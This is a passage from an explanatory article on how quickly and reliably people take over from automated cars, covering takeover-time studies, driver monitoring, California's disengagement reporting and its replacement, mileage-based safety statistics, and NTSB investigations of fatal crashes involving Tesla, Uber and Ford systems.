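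1. **Perceive.** The car issues a *takeover request*, a signal to resume driving, and she notices it. Requests that were only visual took drivers about 1.4 seconds longer to answer than those with sound or vibration.
2. **Understand.** She looks up and works out what is wrong.
3. **Choose.** She decides whether to brake or steer. Other traffic added about half a second on average, probably because drivers had to check whether the next lane was free.
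4. **Move.** She puts down the phone and gets her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedal. In another experiment by Zhang, moving the arms took longer than perceiving the warning and thinking about it.
5. **Act.** She brakes or turns the wheel. Many researchers stop the clock once the wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal is a tenth of the way down.

At that point the car has barely begun to slow or turn. A takeover time therefore includes noticing and deciding but only the start of correcting, and the person has to finish all three before the harm occurs.

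### What the averages hide

The 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, yielded 520 mean takeover times. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car going 70 miles an hour travels about 85 meters in 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of each change.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
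|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 seconds |
| Driver is doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Car issues a request, rather than none | −0.58 seconds |
| Driver is taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |

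The effects of closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each rest on five studies or fewer. The overall average may understate how long a car owner needs for her first urgent takeover, which may come after months of uneventful trips. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the times come from participants who had just practiced.

The 520 means have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much the averages differ between experimental conditions, not between people. An average can hide a very slow individual. If 19 people take 2 seconds each and one takes 16, the mean is 2.7 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the 520 figures takeover "cases", although each is a group's mean or an estimate of it. Participants who never reacted usually have no takeover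 time, and leaving them out makes the average look better than it should.

Nearly all of the participants were in driving simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, count only three studies on real roads and two on test tracks. This could bias the results in either direction. People may react more slowly in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, but they may also react faster because they know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen. Liang and his co-authors' review contrasts the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is reading would take over.

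A fast takeover can still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded sooner, but the quality of the maneuver depended more on *spare capacity*, the gap between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands. According to *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver took over without a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

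Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model of the pooled data to estimate takeover times in an urgent situation with an audible request, a visual non-driving task and no other traffic. The estimate was 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 17 meters in the extra time. The system's task is driving at both levels, so the comparison bears directly on autonomy, and critics of autonomy would predict the slower takeover at Level 3 or above. But only 62 of the 520 mean takeover times came from Level 2, and the researchers suspect that Level 3 experiments also gave people more time and more absorbing things to do.

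### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long people take to resume driving when nothing is urgent. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator, traveling at 70 miles an hour, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The fastest covered about 60 meters in that time and the slowest about 800.

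The driver who took 25.7 seconds might have been able to act much sooner. Zhang and colleagues distinguish being able to take over quickly from being motivated to, and people with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. This is also the most likely reason for the 19.79-second mean in the pooled data, which came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Still, a company can't plan a routine handover around the average driver if some people take ten times as long. Stanton argues that designers should accommodate the full range of takeover times.

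For an emergency, the calculation has to include the road that the car needs for braking. Suppose a car traveling at speed *v* warns its driver *B* seconds before it would hit a stationary truck. *B* is the *time budget*. If the driver starts to brake after *T* seconds and slows at a constant rate *a*, the car stops in time only if

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) < *vB*, or *T* < *B* − *v*/(2*a*).

At 70 miles an hour, with braking at 5 meters per second squared, the last term is 3.1 seconds. A time budget of 7 seconds therefore leaves the driver 3.9 seconds to start braking, and a budget of 10 seconds leaves 6.9.

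The number of drivers who would miss those deadlines depends on the spread of takeover times as well as the average. Individual times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate in their review, the standard deviation within a group ranged from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. The example below assumes a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such data.

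| Invented group of drivers | Mean | Standard deviation | Too late with a 7-second budget | Too late with a 10-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar to one another** | 2.72 s | 1.0 s | 12% | 0.3% |
| **More varied** | 2.72 s | 1.8 s | 19% | 3.3% |
| **More varied, but faster on average** | 2.22 s | 1.8 s | 13% | 2.6% |

With a 10-second budget, the varied group has about 12 times as many late drivers as the uniform group, despite having the same mean. Making the varied group half a second faster on average helps only a little. The percentages are not forecasts, because a driver might brake harder or steer around the truck. A smooth curve also leaves out sleeping drivers. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from extremes beyond the 99.999th percentile, which no experiment with 20 or even 100 participants could measure, so they decline to say what time budget would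 be safe.

### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* examines what happens after the driver has started to act. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers in everyday driving, by 364 drivers in 99 car models with Level 2 systems. Each recording covers the ten seconds before the system disengaged and the ten seconds after. They excluded planned maneuvers, such as turns and stops at red lights, and kept 6,206 events in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

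In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started doing so before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Simulator studies measure takeover time from a request to take over, but many of these drivers stepped in without one, so the recordings do not provide a takeover time in that sense.

In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Its *time-to-collision* is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters a second has a time-to-collision of 3 seconds. In 78.5% of these events, the smallest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

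The explanation is partly mechanical. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then time-to-collision changes at the rate

−1 + *sb*/*c*².

The time to collision starts to rise only when *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*. For the car 30 meters behind, that means slowing by more than 3.3 meters per second squared relative to the vehicle ahead, which takes firm braking. When the driver has only just started to press the pedal, the time to collision is still falling.

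So even a prompt and skillful driver would often appear among the 78.5%. The figure shows that a takeover time of, say, two seconds understates how long the danger lasts. It does not show that drivers made matters worse, and Wang and Zhou say they can't tell what would have happened if the system had stayed on. They estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds, meaning that the car had stopped closing in or had regained its earlier margin.

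The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous cases, and in 43% the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those, the recorded signals omitted that vehicle, showed it late or didn't match the video. The recordings don't show whether the car's own sensors were at fault. But a driver who sees a truck clearly may be unable to tell whether the software has detected it, and has to decide how long to wait before braking.

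The sample has serious limits. The recordings come from cars fitted with equipment based on openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can install themselves. In about two-thirds of the clips, the equipment only recorded while the factory system drove. Some of the drivers were in the Tampa area, and the rest volunteered their data. People who fit such equipment may well know more about automation than most owners, and some contributed far more clips than others. The data contain only disengagements, so they leave out any driver who failed to notice a hazard while the system stayed on. Without a record of uneventful driving, nobody can calculate how often takeovers go wrong.

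### Would a longer warning be enough?

A carmaker could argue that this is a design problem, and that drivers will cope if the car warns them early enough. There is good evidence for part of this argument. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, found that the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds in experiments with a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds in those with a 7-second budget. Drivers used some of the extra time before acting, but the time they had left still rose from about 1.9 to 4 seconds.

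It is less clear how long the warning should be. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published since 2010 and report wide agreement that takeover times vary greatly between drivers and situations. They conclude that no fixed warning time can suit everyone. Recommendations from the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers have no common standard for a good takeover. They also propose that takeovers get worse again if the warning comes too early, since drivers may take it for a false alarm. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to data across a full range of warning times.

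In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the same group (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested a 7-second budget by asking 57 people in a simulator to steer around a collision ahead at 100 km/h, nine times each. Nobody crashed, but most wanted more time. Drivers performed best when they had 5 or 6 seconds left after taking over, which implies a budget of about 8 seconds for someone with an average takeover time. Mercedes-Benz already allows 10 seconds in its Level 3 cars.

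With the same 7-second warning, drivers on busier roads braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk. This supports the case for restricting a system's operating domain, because taking over is easier for the driver if the system works only in light traffic. It also suggests that restricting the domain can help people correct an error even if the car doesn't slow down.

The experiment made taking over easier by issuing each request only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. In Eriksson and Stanton's study, the interval was 30 to 45 seconds. Neither study tested drivers who had done nothing for an hour, the condition that worried Bainbridge.

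A longer warning also requires the car to predict when it will reach its limits. That is realistic for a highway exit on the route, but at 70 miles an hour, giving 10 seconds' notice of a stationary object means recognizing it more than 300 meters away. The 150-meter detection range that the United Nations regulation requires at 130 km/h gives only about 4.2 seconds. If something appears at that range, the car can't give its driver 10 seconds and has to respond by itself. Liang and colleagues accept that their approach is mainly for situations that are not urgent, since a sudden cut-in leaves little time to allocate. A Level 2 car may give no warning.

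### Can the car keep its driver attentive?

For Level 2, the usual answer is *driver monitoring*, in which sensors check the driver's hands or eyes and the car issues reminders. Two reports from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, show why it is needed. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the likelihood of a driver seeming disengaged more than doubled over the first month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later study in which one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using Pilot Assist.

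IIHS also studied 14 people new to partial automation who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to Fast Company Middle East. On average they responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Quartz reports that initial reminders became 26% more frequent between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate of escalation to stronger warnings fell by 64%.

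The drivers seem to have learned how to satisfy the sensor rather than become more attentive, since first reminders rose while escalations fell. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, told CarExpert that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behaviour", but that better safeguards are needed to turn this into attentive driving. Fourteen people are too few to show how common the pattern is. The sensor also responded to movement of the wheel, whereas a camera that follows the driver's eyes, as in Ford's system, is harder to satisfy with a nudge.

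Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to take over in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

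These drivers completed the first stage of a takeover, seeing the object, but failed at the second, realizing that they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera would have rated them attentive. People may take more risks on a test track than on a public road, since they might assume that someone has made the experiment safe. But more than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though the researchers had removed the two failings that monitoring can detect.

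Monitoring can still catch drivers who are asleep or holding a phone, who are the most likely to be among the slowest to take over, but it can't make an alert driver expect a failure she has never seen. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. The second option gives the driver more to do, which removes much of the convenience people buy these systems for.

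Bainbridge had already reached a stricter conclusion about failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. She thought they require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Many failures on a highway develop that fast. The automatic response she calls for would make the car more autonomous, since it would have to correct its own errors without waiting for the person who is supposed to supervise it.

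## What do disengagement reports show?

Most takeover experiments use simulators, but California has a much larger record from real roads. Since 2014 it has required companies that test automated cars there to report each *disengagement*, a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. Reporters and campaigners often rank companies by test miles per disengagement, although the state's DMV says it did not design the reports for such comparisons.

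### What companies had to report

The California rule *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a disengagement in a car with a safety driver when the system detected a failure and automated driving stopped, or when the driver had to take immediate control to keep the car safe. In a car without a driver, a disengagement meant that safety required deactivating the system. Each company reported once a year where its disengagements had happened, what had caused them, and whether the software, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated them. It also reported how many miles each car had driven itself each month.

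The rule applied only to testing, so a company with a permit to deploy its cars commercially did not have to report disengagements from that service. The reports also left out private roads, simulations, tests in other states and systems below Level 3, which meant that takeovers by drivers of Level 2 cars were not counted.

The last annual figures cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies logged more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driverless. A year earlier, 552,895 of about 4.5 million test miles were driverless, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged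 by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, and most of that driving fell outside the reports.

### Why did Nuro's figure fall?

Nuro supplies the self-driving technology for a taxi service that Uber plans to launch. In 2024, its test cars drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements, or one every 2,044 miles. In 2025, they drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles. These are DMV figures reported in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, a press release from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes a ballot measure Uber has filed. If a car covered 30 test miles a day, its supervisor would have taken over about every 68 days at the 2024 rate and about every 22 days at the 2025 rate.

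Chance can't plausibly explain the change. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over the distance it drove in 2025, but it had 244. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved its cars to harder roads or told its drivers to be more cautious.

Harder roads could account for the entire fall in miles per disengagement. Claims Journal reports that safety drivers intervene more often in congested cities than on highways. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a car needs a takeover every 500 miles in a busy city center and every 5,000 miles elsewhere. If it does 16% of its driving in the center, it averages about 2,050 miles per disengagement. If that share rises to 75%, the average falls to about 645, even with the same software. The published reports aren't detailed enough to rule out such a shift, because companies listed the type of road for each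 disengagement but gave their mileage only by car and month. A researcher can therefore count Nuro's disengagements on city streets but can't calculate its miles per disengagement there.

It is just as hard to tell how many disengagements were only precautionary. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, explains in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Robohub, 2019) that safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable. Waymo replays these moments in a simulator to see what its car would have done without the driver. Some replays show no problem, others show the car drifting out of its lane with nobody in the way, and a few show it hitting something. Software also disengages by itself when an internal check fails, even if the finished product could handle the fault and keep driving. The old rule did not require companies to report what their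 replays showed.

Very few of Nuro's takeovers can have prevented a serious crash. Templeton estimates that human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. If each of Nuro's disengagements in 2025 had prevented such a crash, its software would have been about 770 times as crash-prone as human drivers.

Comparing companies is also difficult because each company decides what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. Waymo averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025, and Zoox, another robotaxi company, averaged 60,682. Zoox's average is based on only 20 disengagements, so random variation alone gives it a plausible range of roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Tesla reported no disengagements in 2019, but its only reported automated trip was 12 miles long, which is too short to show much about reliability.

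Companies have criticized the figures for years. Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, said it was "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in automated transport, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement. He has a point, since Nuro presumably knows which roads its cars used and what it told its drivers, and could explain the fall far better than outsiders can.

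### A count of corrections by people

Even if the reports explained every disengagement perfectly, they would be poor evidence about control because they count only the errors that somebody caught. Suppose two companies' cars drive the same distance and the software in each makes 100 errors that need correcting. The first company's attentive safety driver catches 95 of them, so it reports 95 disengagements, while the second company's complacent driver catches 60, so it reports 60. The second company's miles per disengagement are 58% higher, although its software is no better and its driver has less control. Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments suggest that this worry is realistic.

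Publishing disengagement rates may distort the figures and make testing more dangerous. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, said that measuring companies by these rates creates an "odd incentive" because safety drivers feel pressure not to intervene. A driver who hesitates for that reason improves the company's statistics but has less time to prevent a crash.

Most disengagements disappear when a company removes the safety driver. If the software steers a supervised car around a parked van and into the path of a bus, the safety driver brakes and the company records a disengagement. If a driverless car makes the same error, the bus driver may brake or the vehicles may collide, but nobody in the car takes over. The old rule did cover driverless tests, and a passenger or remote operator could initiate a disengagement, but neither is likely to react in time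 to an error like this. A lower count after the driver is removed is therefore not evidence of better software, and researchers can't use these counts to compare supervised cars with driverless ones, as a test of autonomy requires.

Whether a fault leads to a disengagement or a crash can depend on whether someone is at the wheel. In October 2021, a diagnostic function in a driverless Pony.ai test car wrongly flagged a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location, and the driving system shut down. Within 2.5 seconds the car had hit a street sign, according to the California State Assembly. An alert tester, who can often take over in little more than a second, might have prevented the crash, and the fault would then have been one more disengagement in an annual report. When California later let Pony.ai resume testing, it required a safety driver.

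### How much can miles prove?

An alternative is to count miles without a serious crash instead of takeovers. A death is much easier to interpret than a disengagement, but deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before an absence of deaths is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *N* miles is

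*e*^(−*rN*).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Then *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

95% upper bound on *r* ≈ 3/*N*.

Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company with no fatal crashes would need

*N* ≈ 3 / (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles.

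Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a distance of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance, and the same fleet would need 400 years to drive it.

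The calculation treats each death as a separate event, but one crash can kill several people. Driverless Future counts fatal crashes instead and arrives at 291 million miles. The required mileage also rises quickly if the fleet has any fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 395 million miles to support the same claim against a rate of 1.2.

By this standard, California's test miles are weak evidence about deaths. For 9 million miles with no fatal crash, the upper bound on the death rate is about 33 per 100 million miles, 28 times the human rate. Ordinary drivers would have about a 90% chance of covering that distance without a death. In 2016, Paddock warned that even 10 million automated miles would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety (Fortune, 2016). No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million. By the end of June 2026, though, Waymo had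 driven more than 270 million miles without a driver.

Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. That is still far more than the 50,000 miles California now requires an ordinary car to complete at each stage of testing. Human drivers would have about a 96% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported injury, so a clean record over that distance is hardly evidence of safety. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority pointed out in its *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 20 days. It asked for at least 1 million miles, but human drivers would have a 46% chance of a clean record even over that distance.

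The 3/*N* rule assumes that we know only the car's mileage. A researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety specialists, calls this unrealistic because developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. He and his colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers could already justify. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and they depend heavily on that initial confidence. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but companies keep changing their software and moving to new streets, so a clean record with last year's software in Phoenix is weaker evidence about this year's software in San Francisco.

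### What replaced disengagements

California first planned to expand disengagement reporting. Its 2024 draft rules would have made the reports monthly and extended them to deployed services, according to San Francisco's transport agency, which welcomed both changes (SFMTA, 2024). The industry was "collectively opposed" and saw no connection between disengagements and safety, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025). Companies said they relied on more direct measures, such as crash rates compared with those of human drivers. The DMV sided with them and dropped the reports altogether.

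In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It said the old rule had made companies report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. But the rule's wording covered only failures and takeovers needed for safe operation. A clearer definition might have solved part of the problem, but it could not have made disengagement counts useful for cars without drivers.

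The rules California adopted in April 2026 introduce several measures, some of which the state is phasing in. A *system failure* is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In tests with a safety driver, it counts if the driver takes over as a result. An *immobilization* occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. A *braking event* is a slowdown of at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles an hour), with braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

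| What companies must report | Tests with a safety driver | Driverless tests | Deployed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengagements (old rules)** | Yes | Yes, with a different definition | No |
| **System failures** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Immobilizations** | No | Yes | Yes, if driverless |
| **Braking events** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Miles driven** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding mileage for deployed services fills a large gap, because the rate of immobilizations can't be calculated without it. Braking events are the only new measure of driving behavior that applies to tests both with and without a safety driver. They don't depend on anyone deciding to report unease, but they are also ambiguous, because hard braking may mean that the car responded well to a child running into the road or that it had been driving too fast past a school.

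San Francisco's SFCTA asked the state to keep disengagement rates as one measure among several, and to collect the same data for testing and deployment. The city's SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but called the new definition of a system failure "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old term. It warned that the 35-mile-an-hour threshold would probably exclude all braking events in San Francisco, where almost no streets except freeways have limits that high. It also feared that a car could block a street for 30 minutes while waiting for remote help without its company counting this as an immobilization. SFMTA asked for mileage by county and large city, so that researchers could compare similar places. The adopted rules kept the speed threshold and the reference to an "active" lane.

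The new definition may also leave out some of the most useful evidence about human control. For example, a safety driver might brake because the software misjudged a cyclist's path, even though every sensor and computer was working. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required the driver to act. Under the new definition, a company could argue that it has no system failure to report because nothing malfunctioned.

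## What did crash investigators find had failed?

Disengagement reports cover errors that a person caught. When nobody catches an error and someone dies, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may investigate. It reconstructs the last seconds before the crash, largely from the car's recordings, and names a *probable cause* and any contributing factors. It does not decide who is legally to blame, and it can recommend changes but not order them.

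In each of the five crashes below, a person was supposed to be supervising the car. Four of the cars had Level 2 systems, and the fifth was a test car with a paid operator at the wheel.

### Williston: a road with cross traffic

In May 2016, a truck turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla running on Autopilot. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* reports that the NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which the agency attributed to overreliance on the automation. The NTSB also criticized Autopilot's design for letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

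Tesla intended Autopilot for highways with entrance and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses. The software did not enforce this, so it kept working on a road where trucks could turn across the car's path. It checked whether the driver was paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

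Of the five cases, Williston most strongly supports restricting the operating domain. If the software had not worked on roads with cross traffic, the driver would have had to steer, and would probably have been watching the road. After the crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to add safeguards that would stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. It also asked for a better way to check that drivers were engaged. By February 2020, Tesla had gone 882 days without formally responding, according to Duffy (2020).

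### Mountain View: an error the driver had seen before

On the morning of March 23, 2018, another Tesla was heading south on a highway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot steering. Ahead, a left exit lane split from the main lanes, leaving a paved wedge between them that ended at a concrete barrier. The car moved left into the wedge and hit the end of the barrier at about 71 miles an hour. The driver died of his injuries.

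According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the crash probably happened because Autopilot's limitations caused it to steer into the wedge and the driver did not respond. He probably failed to respond because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The car's weak monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. The driver's injuries were worse because the state had not repaired the cushion at the end of the barrier after an earlier crash wrecked it. A working cushion might have saved him without any change to the car.

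The driver had corrected the same steering error in the same area before and had told relatives that it had happened there several times, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Unlike the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments, he had seen the car fail before, but this experience could not help him while he was looking at his phone.

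This crash fits the argument against autonomy better than the other four crashes do, because the car acted on the software's mistake before anyone had checked it. Restricting Autopilot to highways with ramps would have made no difference, since the car was on such a highway. Tesla would have had to exclude that interchange, which it could have done only if it had learned of the driver's earlier corrections and acted on them. Drexler's argument that cars can learn as a fleet depends on companies collecting such corrections and acting on them.

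The NTSB issued nine new recommendations and repeated seven old ones, according to ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*. The recipients included Apple, other phone makers and the car safety regulator.

### Tempe: detected but not understood

Five days before the Mountain View crash, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had given the car a small operating domain. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software ran only on routes that Uber had mapped, at no more than 45 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or snow. Uber's test cars had driven this route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times.

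The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table below refers to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| **6** | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| **5.6** | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
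| **5.2** | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| **4.2 to 2.7** | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| **2.6** | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then traveling along the next lane |
| **1.5** | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
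| **1.2** | She is a bicycle in the car's path, it is too late to steer around her, and the software holds back its braking for one second |
| **About 1** | The operator looks up |
| **0.2** | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| **0.02** | The operator turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crosswalk and Uber's design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere.

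The car could have stopped in time if its software had made a correct prediction either 3.9 seconds before impact or when it first classified the woman as a bicycle. The software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, and could increase the braking by up to 5 meters per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 45 miles an hour takes about 42 meters. The car was about 74 meters away at the first moment and, judging by its recorded speeds, about 49 meters away at the second.

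By the time the software detected the danger, the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so it programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After that second, the car would use the permitted braking if it could still prevent a crash; otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. As a result, the car did not brake hard when hard braking could only have made a crash less severe.

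The operator was supposed to make up for these limitations. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show, and she was looking down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked its recordings of them. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

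The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the simulation suggests that a simple function that acts without human approval could have saved her.

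After the crash, Uber gave the car more freedom to brake. It made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving, and changed the software to brake hard even when it could not prevent a crash. It also changed the software to keep its record of an object's movements after reclassifying it. Uber strengthened human supervision too, by putting a second operator back in the car and monitoring operators' attention in real time.

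### San Antonio and Philadelphia: approved roads, stationary cars

Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, avoided two weaknesses that the NTSB had found in Tesla's. Its hands-free mode works only on approved highways with ramps, for which Ford has detailed maps, and a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calls the restriction to approved roads beneficial. But it describes two crashes, eight days apart, in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars on those roads.

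The first crash was in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of February 24, 2024. A Honda had stopped in the center lane of an interstate. Its driver was very drunk, which may be why it had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the driver of the approaching Ford could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. He was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. The car warned him to watch the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for one second in total, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The Ford hit the Honda at about 75 miles an hour without braking, and the Honda's driver died.

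The second crash was in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. A Ford hit the Hyundai at 72 mph, again without braking, and the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit, and an image from the car's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

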